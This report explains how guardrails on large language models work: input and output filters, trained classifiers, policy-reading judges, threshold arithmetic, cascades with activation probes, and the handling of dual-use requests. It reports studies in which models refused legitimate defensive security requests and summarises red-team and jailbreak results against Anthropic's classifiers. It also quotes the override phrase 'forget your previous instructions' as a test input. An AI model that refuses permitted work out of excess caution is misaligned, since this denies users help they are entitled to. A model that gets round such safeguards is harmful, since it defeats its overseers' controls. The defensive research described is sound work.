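# Guardrails for large language models: how they work, how they are customised, and who is exempt from them

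## What guardrails are and where they sit

A guardrail is a technical control that sits outside a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It checks what goes into the model or what comes out, and acts on whatever breaks a rule. The rule may concern weapons advice, insults, personal data, invented facts, or a subject that a business does not want its chatbot to discuss. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a guardrail more generally as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as a user's message and the model's reply, and determines whether and how to act to reduce the risk in them.

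Training can make a forbidden reply unlikely without ruling it out, because a model samples its text from a probability distribution. Companies therefore add a guardrail, which *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) writes as a function $G$ applied to the model's output. Given a prompt $x$, the model $M$ generates text $y \sim M(y \mid x)$, and the user receives $y' = G(M(y \mid x))$. A policy function $\pi$ gives 1 to text that may pass and 0 to text that the guardrail must reject or suppress. The formula for $y'$ covers only a check on the output, but most deployed systems check $x$ as well. Because $G$ is separate from $M$, an operator can update or replace the guardrail without retraining the model, as Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues point out in *Foundation Models as Guardrails*.

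Websites were filtering users' posts and comments before today's chatbots existed, and services such as OpenAI's Moderation API later offered similar screening to developers who build on language models. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety screens both text written by people and text generated by AI. In 2023 NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that lets developers write rules as a program to screen and steer conversations. According to *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), the toolkit had topical guardrails to keep a conversation on its subject, safety guardrails against misinformation and inappropriate content, and security guardrails to stop the model from running malicious code or calling risky outside applications. By 2026, according to *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), it had checks for input, dialogue, document retrieval, the execution of actions, and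 output. Meta's Llama Guard is instead a language model fine-tuned to sort prompts and replies into categories that the developer specifies.

### Who is involved

The provider is the company that runs the model and sets the guardrails that customers can't change on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic provide their own models, and Microsoft is also a provider when it sells access to models through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. A deployer is a business or developer that builds a product on the provider's model, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant. The end user is the person who types the question. A company can be both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

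The difference between deployer and end user matters when OpenAI cuts off access for misuse. OpenAI recommends that deployers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for the end user, scrambled so that it carries no personal information. If one person keeps asking for something dangerous, OpenAI can then block that person without blocking the deployer's other customers. Without identifiers, the whole organisation risks losing access.

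An exemption is a provider's permission to use a model with some guardrails reduced or off, and a privileged user is a person or account that has one. In Foundry, for instance, Microsoft lets only approved customers turn off the filters for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer of that bank asks its assistant about a loan. Before any software examines the question, the provider reads the key that identifies the bank, and perhaps a code for the customer, and looks up how to treat them. The result can change every later step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the tests and safeguards for a model released in September 2026, describes stricter limits on what the model will answer for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and looser limits for vetted researchers, whose use is still monitored. An account's past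 requests also matter. Under the checks that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model.

The input filter comes next. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models. The filter checks the question against all the deployer's configured policies in parallel to save time. If the question breaks one, the customer sees a message the deployer wrote in advance, and the deployer pays for the check but not for an answer from the model. The policies can be business rules as well as safety rules. AWS gives the example of a banking application that blocks requests for illegal investment advice.

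Some deployers build their own filters. In a trial of a mental-health chatbot, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, the researchers fine-tuned a model to classify every free-text message as on or off topic. When a message was off topic, the software steered the user back to the conversation. Gibberish and "forget your previous instructions" counted as off topic, but the typo "maybr" did not.

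An input filter may also check much more than what the customer typed. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory from earlier conversations. An attached document can therefore trigger a block on an innocent question.

A question that passes the input filter reaches the model together with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions ("answer only questions about our accounts"). The model produces a reply, which may be a refusal, and an output filter checks it. In Bedrock, this check works much like the input check, except that the filter can also mask part of the text and let the rest through.

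Most chatbots stream their replies word by word, so a filter that waited for the full reply would delay it. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs small classifiers (trained models that score how likely something is to belong to a category) on the numerical activity inside the model while it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the software pauses the stream, and a separate check examines the text before the stream resumes or ends. Although these classifiers read activity inside the model, they still count as guardrails because OpenAI trains them separately and they don't change the model itself.

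An AI system that acts through software tools, for example to look up an account or send a payment, is called an agent. Microsoft lists two checkpoints for agents besides the user's input and the final output: the call the agent sends to a tool and the response the tool returns. Each check covers only the point where it is applied. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent also replaces the underlying model's guardrail entirely. If a deployer sets a violence filter only on the agent's input and output, tool calls and responses are not scanned for violence.

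Finally, the system may log what happened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic required every user of its Claude Fable 5 model to accept that it would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and that some outside evaluators withheld their confidential test questions for that reason. A request that the system allowed can also affect a later review of the user's account. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross its risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and in certain cases to a human reviewer, who may restrict or ban them.

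### What a guardrail can do

Blocking is the most familiar action, and gives the user a refusal or a fixed message instead of an answer. Redaction removes only the offending part. For example, when a call centre summarises its conversations, the guardrail can replace each caller's name with a tag such as {NAME}. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes this option as available only for sensitive information filters. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* describes other actions for agents, including handing the conversation to a different agent and generating a new reply under special instructions.

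Fallback passes the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses it for the Fable models, whose skill in biology and hacking the company considers too dangerous to offer without limits. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged biology question goes to Claude Opus 5 and a flagged request for hacking techniques goes to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked without fallback. Deployers who use Anthropic's programming interface have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, flagged requests are blocked.

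A guardrail can also send a warning, either in the chat or by email to the account holder, and it can record what it found. Recording and blocking can each run without the other. Bedrock has a "detect" mode that reports every hit and stops nothing, so that a deployer can look for mistakes before customers encounter them. Microsoft offers the same choice for models under the names "annotate" and "annotate and block". A provider could therefore lift a block for a privileged user and still keep a full record of what that user does. Both functions can also be turned off together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting at Anthropic that disabled both, after which nobody could find the flagged conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

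Developers also choose whether to tell the user about an intervention. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to degrade answers to some requests about building advanced language models, without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry among researchers, who objected to the secrecy even more than to the limit. Within days, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that such requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8".

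### Neighbouring controls

Writers often call several related controls guardrails too. The closest is safety training, which makes the model itself inclined to refuse some requests. The two can look identical to a user because both end in a refusal, but engineers can tell them apart by switching the guardrails off and repeating the request. When OpenAI tested Astra with none of its production safeguards running, the model refused 91.5% of a set of prompts written to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. That figure measures only the effect of training, but many published figures mix the two. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on, it counted both outright blocks and the model's own refusals, so the guardrails' contribution cannot be separated out from its results.

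A system prompt is weaker than either. It gives the model instructions, but the model may fail to follow them, or a user may get it to ignore them. Microsoft sells a guardrail called Prompt Shields to detect messages meant to override system instructions or safety training. Such a product is useful only if it can still work when the instructions and training fail.

Usage policies are written rules on what customers may do, and they apply even when no software enforces them. OpenAI may act against an account that shows a pattern of escalation towards harm, even if each request could be legitimate on its own. Access control determines who may use a model or feature, whereas a guardrail determines what may pass between those users and the model. The account check at the start of a request is access control, although its result often determines which guardrails apply.

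Sources define "guardrail" differently. Krantz and Jonker, in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, include policies, cleaned training data, encryption and access controls. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) counts training among the ways to build guardrails, and *Large Language Model Safety* describes guardrails as working mostly through system prompts. Dong and colleagues and *DT-Guard* (2026) use the term more narrowly, for a control that monitors and filters a trained model's inputs and outputs. This report uses that narrow sense. The choice matters most for exemptions. A provider can lift a filter for one customer by changing a setting and restore it a minute later, but exempting a customer from safety training requires a separate model, which someone has to build, store and protect.

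### Two kinds of error

A guardrail can err by blocking harmless text (a false positive) or by letting forbidden text through (a false negative). In Fable 5's first week, a journalist at Understanding AI got a false positive when the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. The question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Other false positives occur because the provider deliberately made a rule broad. Anthropic calls its Fable safeguards "intentionally broad" and advises professional biologists and drug developers against using the models for now, because many ordinary questions in virology or toxicology will trigger the safeguards. False positives can also have a small financial cost, since Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything.

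False negatives are harder to see because the guardrail does nothing when they occur. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor of Astra's own actions can miss misaligned behaviour (actions the user did not intend), and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

The two errors tend to pull against each other. Most guardrails act when a score passes a threshold, and Krantz and Jonker describe the usual bargain: a lower threshold catches more bad text and flags more good text along with it. SecureBio's tests of two successive OpenAI models have the same shape, with the caveat that they count the model's refusals as well as the guardrails' blocks:

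| | Harmful requests that got through | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

Astra let through about half as many harmful requests and turned away more than four times as many harmless ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request could do. A provider worried about pathogens will accept refusals that a bank would find absurd. The trade-off can also improve. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, adding detailed exemptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. The new version flagged far fewer harmless requests, and in Anthropic's checks it still generally caught the harmful ones.

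## How a guardrail decides what to block

A guardrail checks a piece of text and either lets it through or acts on it. The cheapest method compares the text with a fixed list of words or patterns. A trained classifier scores the text based on the labelled examples it was trained on. A policy-reading judge is a language model that receives written rules along with the text and assesses whether the text breaks any of them. Large providers combine these methods because those that handle meaning best are also slower and more expensive to run.

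### Fixed rules

To apply a word list, the software standardises the text, for example by converting capitals to lower case and removing stray punctuation, then looks for each listed word or phrase. A pattern matches any text with a given form, such as sixteen digits in a row, which may be a card number. The software can then run the arithmetic check built into real card numbers to rule out most random digits. For files, the software computes a short code called a hash from the contents and compares it with the hashes of files that reviewers have already identified as forbidden.

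Rule-based checks cost almost nothing to run and finish in a tiny fraction of a second. They give the same result every time, and an engineer can point to the exact rule behind a block. They therefore suit anything with a fixed form, such as an account number or a competitor's name.

Keyword lists and fixed patterns make mistakes because they ignore meaning. A list that contains "kill" will block a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. A list can also miss a harmful sentence that has no slur or swear word, such as "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which appears in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for automated moderators. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, a guard built on fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue behaviour but also flagged 78% of harmless behaviour. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour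 and flagged 5.6% of harmless behaviour. Patterns would do much better on card numbers than on an agent's behaviour, where the same command can be routine or malicious.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier's score usually runs from 0 to 1. During training, engineers supply many texts labelled harmful or harmless, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores come close to the labels. The classifier can then recognise a threat even if none of its words are on a list of banned terms.

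A guardrail trained on examples is less reliable on subjects those examples left out. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), two classifiers caught violations of a newly added rule about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the rules in their training. On the *Safety-Flag* benchmark, Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, though some of the harmful items fell outside the categories they were built to cover. Both raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models did on average.

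The examples therefore largely determine what a classifier will catch. Anthropic has language models write the examples for weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. A helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, then wrote questions and answers across these categories. Other software translated and paraphrased them and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request that get forbidden output without permission). The team also added a large amount of harmless text to reduce false positives.

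From this material the team trained two classifiers. One judges the request before the model answers. The other scores the reply after every token, meaning a word or part of a word, so that the software can stop a reply midway. Let $t_{1:T'}$ be the first $T'$ tokens of a reply that will be $T$ tokens long, and let $y$ be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if not. The output classifier learns to estimate $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ by minimising

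$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

The sum penalises the gap at each token between the classifier's current estimate and the correct label for the whole reply, so the classifier learns to predict from the start of a reply how it will turn out. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ continues to train the underlying language model on its original task of predicting the next token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term.

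Anthropic tested a prototype by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people through the security company HackerOne, and about 183 of them took part actively. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. A bug in the surrounding software made one report look successful, because the software went on sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

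The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. For an improved version, the team listed many more harmless categories, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on a smaller model. This version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. However, the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, and the study tested the improved version only against automated attacks. Anthropic also acknowledges that its bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

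The study also separates the effect of the guardrails from that of safety training. The researchers took a random sample of the red teamers' prompts and ran them against different set-ups. About 16% succeeded against the helpful-only model and about 14% against a model with safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The success rate was low even for the unprotected model, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that many answers were no longer harmful.

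Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, at first only against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a constitution with a middle category between prohibited and clearly permitted uses, for requests that may be legitimate but relate to the threat. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that anyone can download. Its rules also define both what to block and which legitimate contexts to allow, such as journalism, victim support and defensive security work. A topic label alone would not teach a classifier which requests to block, because a category like "cyber abuse" includes both harmful and legitimate ones.

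### Language models that read the policy

To add a rule to a trained classifier, engineers must create new examples and retrain it. A policy-reading judge needs no retraining because it receives the policy as text with each request. The same judge can apply a bank's rule against investment advice to one request and a school's rule about material for children to the next.

The simplest kind of judge is an ordinary chat model with the rules in its prompt. Anthropic uses some Claude models this way and fine-tunes others. When Sharma and colleagues compared the two approaches on chemical weapons, their fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run. Developers of more recent judges try to combine the benefits of both approaches by training a model specifically to apply policies that were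 not in its training data.

AdaGuard, which researchers at the bank Capital One released in October 2026, is a judge of this type, built on a small open model from Google. It takes a user's message $x$ and a list of policies $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and returns a verdict of violation or compliance for each (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *ADAGUARD*). Language models often judge hard cases better if they write out their reasoning first, but the user has to wait while they write, and most requests are easy. AdaGuard therefore estimates how hard each policy is to apply to the message and writes out reasoning only for the hard ones.

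The model learned when to reason during training. Whenever it chose to reason about a case, the software also had it judge the same case without reasoning and compared the two verdicts. The model received the highest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the heaviest penalty when reasoning made a right verdict wrong. By the end of training, reasoning corrected the verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it and introduced an error in about 17%, a fairly narrow net gain.

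The usual measure of accuracy for such judges is the F1 score. It combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that really break a rule, with recall $R$, the share of rule-breaking texts that the judge flags: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Kazemi Rad and colleagues average the score over the two verdicts and report it as a percentage:

| AdaGuard's mode | Average time | F1, all tests | F1, unfamiliar policies |
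|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes reasoning | 2.64 s | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| Reasons on hard policies | 7.45 s | 90.3 | 88.2 |
| Always writes reasoning | 11.55 s | 89.7 | 88.2 |

The selective mode scores as well as constant reasoning and takes about two-thirds as long. For a chatbot, the option in the top row may be more attractive because it scores only about a point lower overall than the selective mode and is nearly three times as fast. Longer reasoning can also make a judge worse. In the same tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 90.5 in about 8 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and 82.0 in about 63 seconds at its highest. One weakness of the evidence is that the "unfamiliar" policies came from the same artificial process as AdaGuard's training data. Kazemi Rad and colleagues have yet to test the judge on policies from a live product.

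LPG, short for Latent Policy Guardrail, saves time differently. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) explain in *LPG* that a judge should work out what the user really wants, find the policies that apply, and then give a verdict. LPG does the first two steps using ten "latent tokens", strings of numbers that the model feeds back into itself, instead of words. It writes only the verdict and the number of the broken rule, such as "unsafe, policy 3". During training, it learns what those numbers should contain from a larger model's written reasoning.

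Across two sets of tests, LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy, an F1 score of 77.9 and a response time of 748 milliseconds. A comparable model that wrote out its reasoning took about eleven times as long. LPG's accuracy differed greatly between the two sets. It was right 96.9% of the time on the one that resembled part of its training data. On the harder set, where each case comes with about 14 policies and sometimes as many as 91, it was right 72.2% of the time, barely ahead of the 71.8% for an older judge called DynaGuard-8B. LPG's times can't be compared directly with AdaGuard's, because the teams used different hardware and tests. For example, DynaGuard-8B took 1.3 seconds in LPG's tests and 2.3 seconds, without written reasoning, in AdaGuard's.

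Li and colleagues also tested whether existing judges apply the policies they receive. First they changed only the order of the policies, which should make no difference. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Then they took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in just 36% of these cases, compared with 64% for a general-purpose model half its size and 82% for a version of that model that wrote out its reasoning.

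A judge that fails the deletion test relies more on a general sense of what is harmful, acquired in training, than on the policy it is given. If a deployer removes a rule, the judge may still block the content that rule covered. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this in LPG by varying the policy lists throughout training and making the judge name the rule behind each block.

### Thresholds and rare events

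The trade-off that a threshold sets between the two kinds of error is sharper than it looks, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It catches 95 harmful requests, and it also flags 0.5% of 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 5,000. Of roughly 5,095 flagged requests, fewer than 2% are harmful. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the picture changes:

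| | 0.5% of harmless requests flagged | 0.05% of harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 16.0% |

If $b$ is the share of all requests that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$P = \frac{Rb}{Rb + f(1-b)}.$$

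When $b$ is very small, $f$ mostly determines the result. Increasing recall from 95% to 100% in the first column would raise the share only from 1.9% to 2.0%. If a human reviewer needed two minutes per flag, the first filter would create about 170 hours of work and the second about 20. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point about email phishing filters: a 1% false-positive rate can send analysts 500 legitimate messages a day, and that rate affects their workload far more than recall does.

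The same arithmetic explains why a guard can perform very well in a study but fail in use. In *StepShield*'s test set, 8.1% of the behaviour was rogue, and about 60% of the language-model judge's alarms were correct. At the same error rates, fewer than 2 in 1,000 alarms would be correct if only 100 cases in a million were harmful.

Raising the threshold would also lower recall, so moving from the left column to the right while still catching 95% requires a better classifier. With a given classifier, the practical approach is to set a limit on false positives and catch as much as possible within it. For the improved version of their system, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting several limits. One limit was that the system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of a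 public collection of ordinary multi-turn conversations than an unguarded model did.

A threshold that meets the limit on test data may not meet it with real users. *ConformalGuard* examines a statistical remedy called conformal calibration. In its standard form, the operator collects $n$ harmless texts, ranks their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. A new harmless text from the same source then has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of scoring above the threshold. For a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the operator needs at least 1,999 harmless texts. The guarantee holds only while users keep sending the same kind of text, so a new product feature or a sudden trend in prompts can invalidate it.

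The method also needs scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) studied guards for images and text and found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning were almost exactly 0 or 1, which left hardly any room to adjust the threshold. When false positives were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only a label produced scores much better suited to tuning.

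### A cheap filter followed by a costly one

Running the most accurate model available on every request would be slow and expensive, but a cheaper filter strict enough to catch nearly every harmful request would also block too many harmless ones. Providers therefore have the cheaper filter pass suspicious requests to a better model instead of blocking them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google study, traces this approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a quick check discarded most of the image and slower checks examined the rest.

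A service could screen the same million requests with two filters in sequence. The first uses little computing and has a low threshold, so it catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It passes the roughly 50,100 flagged requests to a second filter that uses more computing. If the second filter catches 95 of the 99 harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones it receives, the service blocks about 595 requests, the same as in the right-hand column above. If the second filter takes 100 times as much computing per request as the first, the two together need about 6% of the computing that the second would need to examine all million requests.

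The 1% is the weak point in this calculation. Harmless requests reach the second filter only if the first has wrongly flagged them, and the second may well make the same mistake. Two filters therefore work best together if they make different mistakes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to its 2025 system. The old output classifier checked replies without the question, so it could pass a reply that seemed harmless by itself. The first change was to replace it with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply and the question together. In red teaming, the new classifier let through fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt as the old design, but it cost 50% more to run.

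The team then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the larger one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. This saved less compute than one might expect because every exchange had to go through the small classifier, which accounted for about 77% of the compute still used.

They therefore replaced it with a probe, a very small classifier that, like OpenAI's on Astra, reads the guarded model's internal activity. The model has to produce that activity anyway, so the probe adds only a simple weighted sum. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe's mistakes also overlapped less with those of the large classifier than the small classifier's mistakes did. In the final system the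 probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the decision rests on both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
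| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the most solid result. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a model, down from 23.7%. The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the old design to 0.05%, when both are measured in the same way, and the two intermediate designs refused even less. Anthropic reports a fall of 87% because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 study.

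Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, which did not work on all the target questions. At the old design's rate, they would have found about four. This is encouraging, but the numbers are so small that the difference could partly be luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small classifier in front, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

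OpenAI divides the work differently, according to its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. The quick filter checks only whether a message concerns biology or computer security. If it does, a policy-reading judge classifies the reply against OpenAI's written list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. A microbiologist may therefore have almost every question examined twice without being refused. On a deliberately difficult set of cases, the combined system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk security material. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate alongside these figures. It built the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra on the same system.

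Extra checks can delay legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop such work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious link to security.

Better probes might reduce the need for a second check that takes more compute. In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the company Reflection AI reported in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that a probe had outperformed a full language model at spotting misuse in computer security. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from AI agents' work, whereas most earlier probes had learned from a single label for a whole conversation or turn. With labels for each passage, the probe could learn to tell a harmful request from the harmless refusal that followed it. Its score also takes account of earlier tokens, so it can follow a task as it develops.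 The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3, and slowed the guarded model's output by only 0.6% when it ran on an additional chip.

Both monitors in that comparison could flag up to 5% of harmless agent sessions. The researchers chose difficult sessions, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But if it stayed near 5%, the probe would stop about 50,000 of every million harmless requests, and the service would still need a second filter to sort them.

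Anthropic also runs slower, offline monitors on conversations that have already taken place. These monitors can use more computing per conversation and are therefore more accurate, but they run too late to block anything. Engineers use them to estimate how often the live classifiers miss harmful text or block harmless text, and use the results to retrain the classifiers.

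## Filtering unsafe, biased and inaccurate output

A guardrail can often recognise an unsafe reply or an insult to a group from the wording. But if a model recommends members of that group for jobs less often, someone has to compare many replies to detect the bias. A false statement can look exactly like a true one until someone checks it against a document or a set of rules.

A filter built to catch one kind of bad output may do poorly at catching others. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma marked only 6% of English misinformation prompts as unsafe, and none of those in Igbo.

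### Hazard categories and severity levels

To filter unsafe text, a provider divides it into hazard categories, such as violence or self-harm, and may also grade how severe each case is. Microsoft uses four main categories in Foundry (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity. For hate, the levels look like this:

| Severity | What it covers | Microsoft's example |
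|---|---|---|
| Safe | Mentions of a group in education, news or statistics | A statement that police should not kill or mistreat Black people |
| Low | Prejudiced or judgemental views, slurs quoted in research | "I hate you! You are so stupid." |
| Medium | Insults, or claims that a group is inferior | A claim that employers should not hire old people |
| High | Propaganda and calls for violence against a group | A call to wipe out a group |

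For each category, the deployer picks the severity level at which the filter starts to act. The "low" setting is the strictest because it flags everything from low severity upwards, although Microsoft's documentation labels it the least restrictive. Text graded safe always passes.

The strictest setting, "low", can hurt the vulnerable users it is meant to protect by blocking their requests for help. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who is struggling after a friend's suicide and asks for advice, which this setting would block. Microsoft also warns that accuracy may vary outside the eight languages in which it trained and tested these text filters.

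### Dual-use requests

A request is dual-use when the answer could serve either defence or attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a thief who has stolen the code and wants to exploit them. If both type the same words, a filter that examines only the text treats them the same way, so it either refuses the programmer or helps the thief. A better classifier can't solve this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two people.

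A request's stated purpose can change a model's answer, even though it adds little information because anyone can type one. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, copy the files and delete the logs. The versions differed only in their opening lines, but the models refused one and complied with the other.

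Honest explanations can also backfire. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack, and none of the requests about analysing logs.

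The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The words themselves may not have caused the gap, because requests containing them may also have asked for riskier things. The evidence that claims of authorisation caused refusals is stronger. Students who said they were defenders or had permission were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. When the researchers removed those statements and sent the same tasks again, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as signs of an attack because attackers often make them. They attribute the refusals to safety training, but a separate filter has no better way to verify a claim in the text.

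Linder and colleagues propose rating a request by what it would accomplish rather than by its stated purpose. Their experts consider how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Scanning a private codebase for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Also writing working exploits for those flaws makes the contribution "meaningful", and then finding targets and attacking them brings it close to full automation. These ratings make a policy more consistent, but they depend on expert judgement. They also cover one request at a time, so they can miss an attack spread over many small requests.

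Anthropic sorts security requests in a similar way. In mid-2026, Anthropic published the four classes that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 use:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
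| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points before criminals do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is everyday work for security professionals and that only the context separates it from a crime: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It blocks all such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust, so verified security workers may get wider access. It also deliberately blocks some low-risk requests as a "safety margin". This margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass.

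The same difficulty arises in biology. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 because their activity looked close to bioweapons research, though the company did not know whether they meant to make a weapon.

### Bias in one reply and across many

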